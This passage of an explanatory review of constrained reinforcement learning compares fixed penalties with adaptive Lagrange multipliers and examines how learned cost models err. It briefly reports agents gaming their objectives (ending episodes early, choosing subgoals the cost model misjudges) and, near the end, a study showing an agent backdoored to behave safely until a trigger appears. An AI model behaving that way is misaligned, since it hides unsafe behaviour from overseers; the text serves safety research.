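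A gap can also arise if the designer is unsure how the world works and wants guarantees for a range of models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example of such a gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single model.

In deep learning, a gap is normal. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. Their main example minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. A fixed penalty minimises cos x + c sin x instead. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, which gives the worst possible value of cos x. At the weight that duality theory recommends,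 about 0.58, the penalised sum is highest at the right answer.

This failure is worse than the one in the one-decision example, where the right policy at least tied for best. Reinforcement learning avoids it only as long as the agent can mix policies freely.

Ramirez and colleagues' other arguments do not depend on the shape of the problem. One is that finding a weight by trial and error takes repeated runs. When they tried to make a network use half its connections, a systematic search needed seven. A method with an adaptive multiplier can do this in one, and in their timings it added less than 6 per cent to the time of a run.

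In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. Twenty penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, were tried, and none brought the average close to that target. The 14 smallest left it at 54 per cent or less, and the other six raised it to 75 or more. With an adaptive multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes reached the target, and accuracy was 84 per cent, compared with 74 for the closest penalty. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might find a suitable weight. All these experiments were in supervised learning, where the data do not depend on what the model does, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

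Their last argument is that a constraint makes developers more accountable, because anyone can check a stated limit and notice when a developer relaxes it. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. They accept, however, that a penalty suits a mere preference or a quantity with no clear threshold. The second exception is relevant to the costs discussed here, because a learned danger score often has no clear threshold.

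### How fixed sums go wrong

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL* (Roy, Girgis et al.) contrasts the reward hypothesis with the unforeseen behaviour that single rewards often produce. Experiments from earlier sections show four forms of this behaviour.

- **The reward pays for the harm.** This probably happened to the agent with intrinsic fear in Seaquest.
- **The agent avoids the task.** In Island Navigation, an ordinary DQN hardly left its start.
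- **The agent ends the episode early.** In Sidewalk, where dying was free, one version of the fear penalty made episodes shorter.
- **The weight stops fitting when the reward changes.** The simulated satellite needed a far larger penalty under one reward than under another.

Rescaling the rewards is the simplest case of the last problem. In the one-decision example, a weight of 12 keeps the robot safe, but no longer does if the hospital doubles all rewards.

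A constraint works well against the first and last of these failures, because the multiplier rises until the agent no longer gains from causing harm. It helps less with the other two. The simulated hand with a budget of 0.01 stayed motionless, so a budget that is too small can also stop an agent from doing its task. And while the multiplier is above zero, the agent still trains on reward minus a weighted cost, so it can still avoid further costs by ending the episode early. The Island Navigation agent improved when it received the distance to the water, even though the penalty stayed the same, so a poor weight was not the only cause of its failure.

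### Adaptive multipliers that overshoot

Defenders of fixed penalties can reply that adaptive multipliers have their own problems. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that cost and multiplier can swing up and down throughout training. The multiplier peaks just as the cost comes back to the limit. It then pushes the cost far below the limit, falls too low, and lets the cost rise again.

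The one-decision example shows why. Suppose the robot changes p gradually in the direction that improves its penalised reward, while λ follows the ordinary update at a speed α:

$$\dot p = 10-\lambda,\qquad \dot\lambda=\alpha\,(p-0.5),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ddot p=-\alpha\,(p-0.5).$$

Dots stand for rates of change. The last equation describes a weight on a spring without friction, so p swings around 0.5 forever. Stooke and colleagues' proportional term makes λ also respond directly to the current excess, with strength β. The equation becomes

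$$\ddot p=-\alpha\,(p-0.5)-\beta\,\dot p .$$

The new term acts as friction, and p settles at 0.5, a mixture that no fixed weight could make the only optimum. This works because the policy changes in small steps. If the robot switched fully to the best policy for each λ, it would still jump between always risky and always safe. The calculation also assumes exact costs and a single adjustable number, so the result is not guaranteed for a neural network. Ramirez and colleagues similarly needed a damped multiplier to solve their cosine problem, where the ordinary update does not converge.

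In Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues used PID control to damp the swings in safety cost of a four-legged robot learning to press buttons, and its violations fell sharply. They also noted that the convergence proofs for ordinary multipliers require λ to change more slowly than the policy, which allows many unsafe policies during training. Rescaling the reward causes trouble for multipliers too. When docking earned twice as many points, the hospital robot's multiplier had to climb twice as far, so the robot stayed over budget for about twice as many updates. Stooke and colleagues developed a second method that removes this dependence on reward scale.

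*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, and treats the ordinary and PID updates as special cases. The evidence so far comes from simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with methods that learn a separate multiplier for each state. These methods oscillate even more, partly because a network that raises the multiplier at a hazard may also raise it for safe states nearby.

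CRPO and similar algorithms have no multiplier, but according to *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024), they can also oscillate, because a step that improves the reward may undo progress on the cost, and vice versa. When the reward and cost directions conflict, the paper's method removes from each the part that opposes the other.

Even a correctly formulated problem can also be hard for the agent to search. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) built a small test in which an agent tries to get near the centre of a forbidden circle. Corridors cut into the circle create several dead ends. They tried five constrained algorithms, including three with multipliers, and none safely reached the best position on the two hardest of the four levels.

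### When a penalty is enough

A fixed penalty does work if the aim is no failure at all. With a budget of zero in the one-decision example, the best policy is always safe, and every weight above 10 produces it. The designer therefore only needs a weight that is large enough. Work on safe value functions proved this for robots whose actions have predictable results. The duality theorem does not cover this case because it requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the budget, and costs cannot be negative.

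Penalties can also enforce a budget in each episode if the agent's state includes the cost so far. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method from 2022 that leaves the reward unchanged until the remaining budget drops below zero, then sets it to minus infinity. An agent that maximises this reward must keep every episode within the budget with probability 1. In the one-decision example, it would never take the risky action, because a cost of 1 exceeds the budget of 0.5. It would earn 0 instead of 5, but meet a stricter requirement than a limit on the average cost.

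*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) extends the idea to limits that allow some bad episodes. Depending on the form of the penalty, this is equivalent to limiting either the cost that only a small share of episodes exceed (the *value at risk*) or the average cost of the worst episodes (the *conditional value at risk*). These results are consistent with the claim that no fixed weight can replace a constraint, because the penalty depends on the history of the episode.

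Another view, from discussions of AI alignment, is that the dispute matters less than it seems, because a constraint is just part of the objective written in a different form. On this view, constrained training is mostly a way of specifying what the agent should do, and only secondarily a way of exploring safely. The designer is indeed responsible for choosing the reward, the cost and the budget, and can get any of them wrong. But the form still affects the result. A designer who wants the hospital robot to take the risk in half its episodes can set a budget of 0.5, whereas no fixed penalty weight can specify that rate.

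## What happens when the learned cost is wrong

A budget of 0.5 limits harm to 0.5 only if the cost is accurate, and a learned cost is always somewhat wrong. If it underestimates danger, the agent may cause more harm than the designer accepted. If it overestimates danger, the agent gives up reward without becoming safer, and may stop doing its task.

### The same error under a budget and under a fixed weight

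In the choice between a risky and a safe action, the risky one had a reward of 10 and a cost of 1. Suppose the model predicts a cost of 0.8. With a budget of 0.5, the agent may take the risky action with any probability p for which 0.8p ≤ 0.5, so it takes that action 62.5 per cent of the time. Its true expected cost is 0.625, a quarter over budget.

A fixed penalty weight of 12 gives a different result. With the correct cost, the risky action is worth 10 − 12 = −2, so the agent never takes it. With the predicted cost, it is worth 10 − 9.6 = 0.4, so the agent always takes it, and the true cost rises from 0 to 1.

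| Predicted cost of the risky action | True expected cost, budget of 0.5 | True expected cost, weight of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Under the budget, the harm grows gradually as the prediction falls, until the agent always takes the risk. Under the fixed weight, the policy stays the same until the prediction drops below about 0.83, and then it reverses. A filter that blocks actions above a threshold switches just as abruptly.

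This contrast is specific to this example. With a weight of 20, the agent would still never take the risk at a predicted cost of 0.8, so the fixed weight would be safer than the budget. The budget also does worse in the earlier example with ten decisions, where the risky actions earned from 10 down to 1 and the budget was 4.5. If the model predicts 0.8 for every true cost of 1, the budget permits 5.625 risks on average instead of 4.5. A weight of 6.5 acts like one of 5.2, so the agent takes five risks instead of four.

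In these cases the model is wrong by the same factor everywhere, but a large error on one attractive action can matter more than a moderate error on all of them. Suppose the agent has a second risky action with a reward of 9 and a true cost of 1, but the model predicts a cost of only 0.1 for it. With a budget of 0.5, the best policy on the predicted cost takes the first risky action 44 per cent of the time and the second 56 per cent. It never acts safely, so its true cost is 1, although its predicted cost is exactly on budget. With a weight of 12, the agent always takes the second action, and its true cost is again 1. Only a weight above 90 would keep it safe.

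### Why models underestimate danger

The simplest reason for a wrong learned cost is that the data contains too few failures. If a state leads to a fall one time in ten, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten visits include no fall. Learning to recognise rare dangers also improves a network's accuracy very little. If one state in a thousand is dangerous, a network that predicts "safe" everywhere is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Censored labels add to the problem when a program records every path that ran out of time as safe.

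Labels from an outdated policy can also be too low. Suppose the hospital robot collected its data at half speed, when it could always brake before the stairs. The labels are correct for those trips but too low for a faster robot in the same places.

A model that was once accurate can forget which states are dangerous. Lipton and colleagues point out that storing all past experience does not prevent this if the network trains on random samples from it. Fifty dangerous states make up 0.5 per cent of 10,000 stored steps but only 0.0005 per cent of 10 million, so random samples rarely include them. The network can also be wrong about unfamiliar states, where its output depends on how it extrapolates. It may predict low danger for a new type of staircase because most states in the data were safe.

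Training can also create underestimates from errors that cancel out on average. When an agent is over budget, its updates favour actions with a low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low only by chance. Suppose ten actions all have a true future cost of 0.5, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The average estimate is correct, but the lowest of the ten is almost always 0.4. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, express this as

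$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a'}\big(Q_c(s',a')+\varepsilon_{a'}\big)\Big]\;\le\;\min_{a'}Q_c(s',a'),$$

where $Q_c$ is the true future cost and each $\varepsilon_{a'}$ is a random error with a mean of zero. Bootstrapping then passes the low estimate back to earlier states. The same effect makes ordinary agents overestimate their rewards, but here the result is a violation of the constraint.

To measure the bias in CPO and in the Lagrangian method with PID control, Gao and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the same policy. Both methods consistently underestimated the cost during training. The researchers call the difference significant but show it only as curves.

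This test checks only the critic, which predicts the total cost, because the simulator supplied the true cost at each step. A learned cost can also be wrong at individual steps. Adding it up over 1,000 episodes would show whether the critic predicts the total correctly, but not whether the total measures real harm.

An agent can also exploit factors that the cost model was not designed to measure. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with two policies. The upper policy picks a nearby subgoal and the lower one moves the robot towards it. When a cost model for single states was the only safety check on the subgoals, the upper policy could learn to pick safe places that the lower policy could not easily reach because they were behind an obstacle. The model assessed each subgoal correctly but did not account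 for the route. Gorbov and colleagues therefore added a critic for the total future cost, with a Lagrange multiplier.

### How many hazards a cost model finds

Gorbov and colleagues also measured how quickly their cost model learned. In their C-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it takes too close to a wall. It senses its own position and joints but not the walls, so the model has to learn from experience where the danger is. Before training the policies, the researchers had the robot take 30,000 random steps and trained the cost model on the results.

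After this warm-up, the model identified only 20 to 30 per cent of the hazardous states, so a policy that relied on it then would have treated most of them as safe. The model took about 500,000 steps to become competent, judging by its F1 score, which combines the share of hazardous states that a model flags with the share of flagged states that are hazardous.

Even that score may be too favourable. Gorbov and colleagues calculated it on 30,000 steps of random movement, which probably covered the area near the start much better than the far end of the maze. The score is therefore weak evidence of the model's accuracy in the places that a trained robot reaches.

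A low cost is weak evidence of an accurate model. In the final results, the robot reached its goal in 88 per cent of attempts, with an average cost of 15.2 against a budget of 25. Three competing methods had average costs of 6.8, 13 and 19.4 but never reached the goal, because, as Gorbov and colleagues explain, their agents mostly stood still.

The average also doesn't show how much the runs differed. The paper reports that the method met its budget consistently, but gives a standard deviation of 17.3 for the cost. If this is the spread across the five training runs, at least one run must have exceeded 25, because costs cannot be negative and values between 0 and 25 with this mean could not vary so much.

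### Why overestimates persist

An agent tends to discover when it has underestimated a state's cost, because it enters the dangerous state and fails. The failure is harmful, but it provides a new label. An overestimate usually goes uncorrected because the agent avoids the state, as in the primacy bias described earlier.

Several methods described earlier can make the learned cost too high, including training on data from a reckless early policy, marking whole stretches of driving as unsafe, and filling half of each training batch with dangerous states.

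Bootstrapping can even lead a critic to classify every state as unsafe. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study a critic whose output b(s, a) is 1 if failure is unavoidable after action a, and 0 otherwise. The correct values satisfy

$$b(s,a)=i(s)+\big(1-i(s)\big)\min_{a'}b(s',a'),$$

where i(s) is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and s′ is the next state. However, the equation also holds if b is 1 everywhere. Each state then counts as unsafe because the next one does, and nothing in the equation contradicts this.

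Castellano and colleagues prove that, if moves have predictable results, every solution except the useless one identifies a region where the agent can avoid failure forever, though the region may leave out some safe states. They report that adding examples the designer knows to be safe helps to prevent training from collapsing to the useless solution.

A safe terminal state can do the same job. In the corridor, the dock's value is fixed at 0. Cell 5 must then be safe because the robot can move from there to the dock, cell 4 must be safe because it leads to cell 5, and so on.

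A discount factor below 1 also rules out the useless solution, since a state's value must then be lower than the next state's. But Castellano and colleagues object that discounting makes the critic less accurate. Designers compensate with cautious thresholds, which restrict exploration further.

### The intrinsic-fear theorem on classifier errors

The first theorem on intrinsic fear bounded the reward an agent loses by using a correct fear model. In their second theorem, Lipton and colleagues consider the loss from an imperfect one. They compare the agent with one that has a perfect fear model, and score both by their average return per step after subtracting the perfect model's penalties.

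The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that each agent finds the best policy for its own fear model, and that the imperfect model is the classifier with the fewest errors on N labelled states. The classifier comes from a family with *VC dimension* v, a measure of how flexible the family is. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most of the order of

$$\lambda\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}\cdot\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{N}\;+\;\frac{\gamma-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}{1-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}.$$

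Here λ is the penalty weight, and $\gamma_{\text{plan}}$ is a discount factor that the agent may use in training instead of the true γ. If the two discount factors are equal, the second term disappears, and the loss is proportional to λ and shrinks as 1/N. A smaller $\gamma_{\text{plan}}$ reduces the effect of classifier errors but also makes the agent give less weight to later rewards. With γ = 0.99, lowering $\gamma_{\text{plan}}$ from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the first term but raises the second from 0 to 0.5, half the range of the reward.

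The theorem shows that more labels reduce the loss, but its bound is too loose to be useful for a realistic network. With the proof's constant of 3,200, the paper's Atari setting of λ = 0.5, and a VC dimension of only 1,000 (far below that of most neural networks), the bound falls below 1 only once the agent has at least 1.6 million labelled states.

The proof's assumptions also exclude some of the most important errors. It uses a result from learning theory that applies to new states drawn from the same distribution as the training states. But the agent is affected by errors in the states its new policy visits, and that policy depends on the fear model. If the model misses the danger in some states and this draws the agent to them, the agent will visit them often even if they were rare in the training data.

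A loss that shrinks as 1/N generally requires that some classifier in the family makes no errors. In the corridor, some visits to cell 3 led to a fall and others did not, so no classifier given only the state can match every label. The theorem also bounds the lost return, not the number of catastrophes. An agent could lose almost no return on average and still fall down the stairs more often than a hospital would accept.

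### Overestimating on purpose

If underestimates are the more dangerous error, a designer can bias the critic the other way. In 2020 this was the idea behind conservative safety critics, which Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*. The critic estimates the probability of failure Q(s, a), and training minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

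The last term is the usual error between the estimate and its bootstrapped target y. The first term lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises those for actions that the current policy π would take. If the policy still acts as it did in the data, the two effects cancel. As the policy moves away from the data, the critic becomes more pessimistic about the policy's actions, and the weight α controls how much.

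The agent uses this critic both in a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier and as a filter. The filter works much like SQRL's, but its threshold is $(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V)$, where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the previous batch of episodes. At γ = 0.99, with a limit of 3 per cent and a recent failure rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is only 0.0002. If the recent failure rate exceeds the limit, the threshold becomes negative and no action can pass the filter.

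Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of the policy after each update is at most

$$\chi+\zeta+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}-\Delta\Big).$$

In this bound, ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the average overestimate, δ limits how far one update may change the policy, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in future cost that the new actions cause in any state. Overestimating danger lowers the bound, while larger policy updates raise it.

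The bound explains why overestimating helps, but in practice it gives little assurance that a particular robot is safe. To guarantee a failure probability below χ, the paper assumes the worst case, $\epsilon_C$ = 2. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the overestimate Δ would then have to be about 28, but the paper caps the critic's estimates at 1. Meeting the guarantee within that cap would require far smaller policy updates, and therefore much slower training.

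The experimental evidence is stronger. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: two where an agent avoids traps, two where a robot arm pushes a block, and one where a four-legged robot walks. With a limit of 3 per cent, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, and earned similar or higher rewards. CPO also ended up with almost no failures, but took longer.

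Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with a limit of zero, the agents failed quite often at first, because the critic was still inaccurate. The method learns about danger only from failures, so an agent that starts without data must fail a few times.

### Several critics instead of one

Another way to detect errors is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their estimates, which tend to differ more where the networks have less data. Suppose five networks give an action danger estimates of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A filter with a threshold of 0.25 would allow the action if it used the mean, 0.2, but reject it if it used the mean of the two highest estimates, 0.4. Ju and colleagues' receding-horizon critic uses this kind of pessimistic average.

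Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces random errors but discards their disagreement, which can signal that a prediction is unreliable. Gorbov and colleagues use this kind of average to predict the robot's next state. They also limit how far ahead the robot plans with these predictions, because the errors accumulate over 10 to 20 steps. A cost model that is accurate for real states can still give the wrong future cost if the predicted states are wrong.

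There is little direct evidence on how well groups of safety critics prevent failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested one, adapted from a 2017 method that teaches robots to return to their starting position, against their own conservative critic. The group eventually had almost no failures, but the conservative critic reached that point much earlier. Bharadhwaj and colleagues were testing a method they had designed, and they trained each method four times. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging about using disagreement as a warning, since their five networks disagreed sharply just before a typical failure.

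Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one, and a pessimistic average makes the agent more cautious wherever data are scarce. The networks can also all be wrong in the same way. If the records contain no falls from a staircase, all five may predict that it is safe, and their agreement gives false confidence.

### Remembering failures

A permanent store of failures, like Lipton and colleagues', keeps the model from forgetting them. This works well for fixed hazards such as a staircase, but the store also keeps hazards that no longer exist and mistakes made by old policies. Gorbov and colleagues train their cost model on a balanced mixture of safe and unsafe states, but this also inflates its estimates.

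To correct the critic's underestimates, Gao and colleagues keep a memory of unsafe states from only the previous version of the policy, so that it matches the agent's current behaviour. The program compares each new state with the ten most similar states in memory and adds an extra cost that increases with the similarity. It raises the weight of this cost when the critic's estimate is below the cost observed in recent episodes, and lowers it when the estimate is above. The weight also shrinks during training, so the extra cost should not distort the final estimate.

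The method, MICE, was tested on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, with six training runs for each. It substantially reduced violations while earning rewards similar to those of existing methods, and it brought the critic's error close to zero. In the running tasks, the agents stayed within their budget of 25 throughout training.

The memory has two weaknesses when the cost is learned. Taken literally, the rule of storing only recent unsafe states leaves the memory empty when the latest policy has visited no unsafe states, which is when forgetting begins. The method also needs to know which states are unsafe. In the experiments, the simulator supplied these labels without error, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real costs may be noisy. They suggest storing states with a high expected total cost, because adding up many steps reduces the effect of a single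 error. This would help with random noise, but not with a cost model that consistently misses a type of hazard.

### Tightening the budget

A designer who expects the model to underestimate danger can set a lower budget. If the model predicts 0.8 for a true cost of 1, a budget of 0.4 restores the intended behaviour, in which the agent takes the risk half the time, for a true cost of 0.5. If the model correctly predicts 1, the agent takes the risk only 40 per cent of the time under that budget and earns 4 instead of 5. When the model overestimates danger, the designer can raise the budget, as Chirra and colleagues did, but has to know the direction of the error first.

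Lowering the budget works well only if the error is similar everywhere. In the example with two risky actions, the model predicted a cost of 0.1 for the second. The budget would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.05 to keep the true cost at 0.5, and this would almost rule out the first action, whose cost the model predicts correctly.

Small errors at each step can also add up to more than the whole budget. If every prediction is too low by 0.001, the total over a 1,000-step episode is too low by 1. A designer who wants at most one failure in a hundred episodes has a budget of 0.01, and cannot compensate by lowering it by 1 because the result would be negative.

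Gao and colleagues also tested agents with a fixed extra cost of 3, 5 or 15 in place of the memory. These agents performed worse, and they committed violations more often with an extra cost of 5 than with 3. Adding caution in every state is therefore a poor substitute for adding it near known hazards.

### Testing against a cost that training has not used

These remedies don't measure how wrong the model is. To find out, someone has to measure the true cost on a sample of trips and keep the results out of training. The hospital could have staff watch recordings of 200 trips and count the contacts. In the original example, the budget is 0.5 contacts per trip and the model predicts 0.8 contacts for each real one, so staff would find about 125 contacts where the model predicted 100. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. If the error is proportional, the ratio of the two counts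 shows how far to lower the budget.

The sample has to come from the current policy, because the states that matter are the ones the robot now visits. It should also show where the errors are, since overestimates in one corridor can cancel underestimates in another and leave the total correct. If the learned cost is a probability of failure, the designer can take the states with a predicted probability of about 10 per cent and check whether roughly a tenth of them led to failure.

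The experiments described so far only partly meet this standard. Gao and colleagues compared the critic with costs from 1,000 episodes, but they trained the agent on the same true cost. The main tests of RLSF and TraCeS scored the agents on the true cost, but the simulated evaluators also based their verdicts on it, so they did not make the mistakes that people would. A sample of ordinary trips can also miss deliberate tampering. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker with access to training can produce an agent that behaves safely until a chosen trigger appears.

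The main difficulty with such a test is that it requires measuring the true cost, and designers often learn a cost when the true one is hard to measure. The test also becomes weaker if the designer keeps adjusting the model until it does well on the same 200 trips, because those trips have in effect become training data. Detecting rare failures requires much larger samples. Distinguishing a contact rate of 1.25 per cent from a permitted 1 per cent takes roughly 8,000 trips, and the hospital would need new ones whenever the robot's policy changed substantially.
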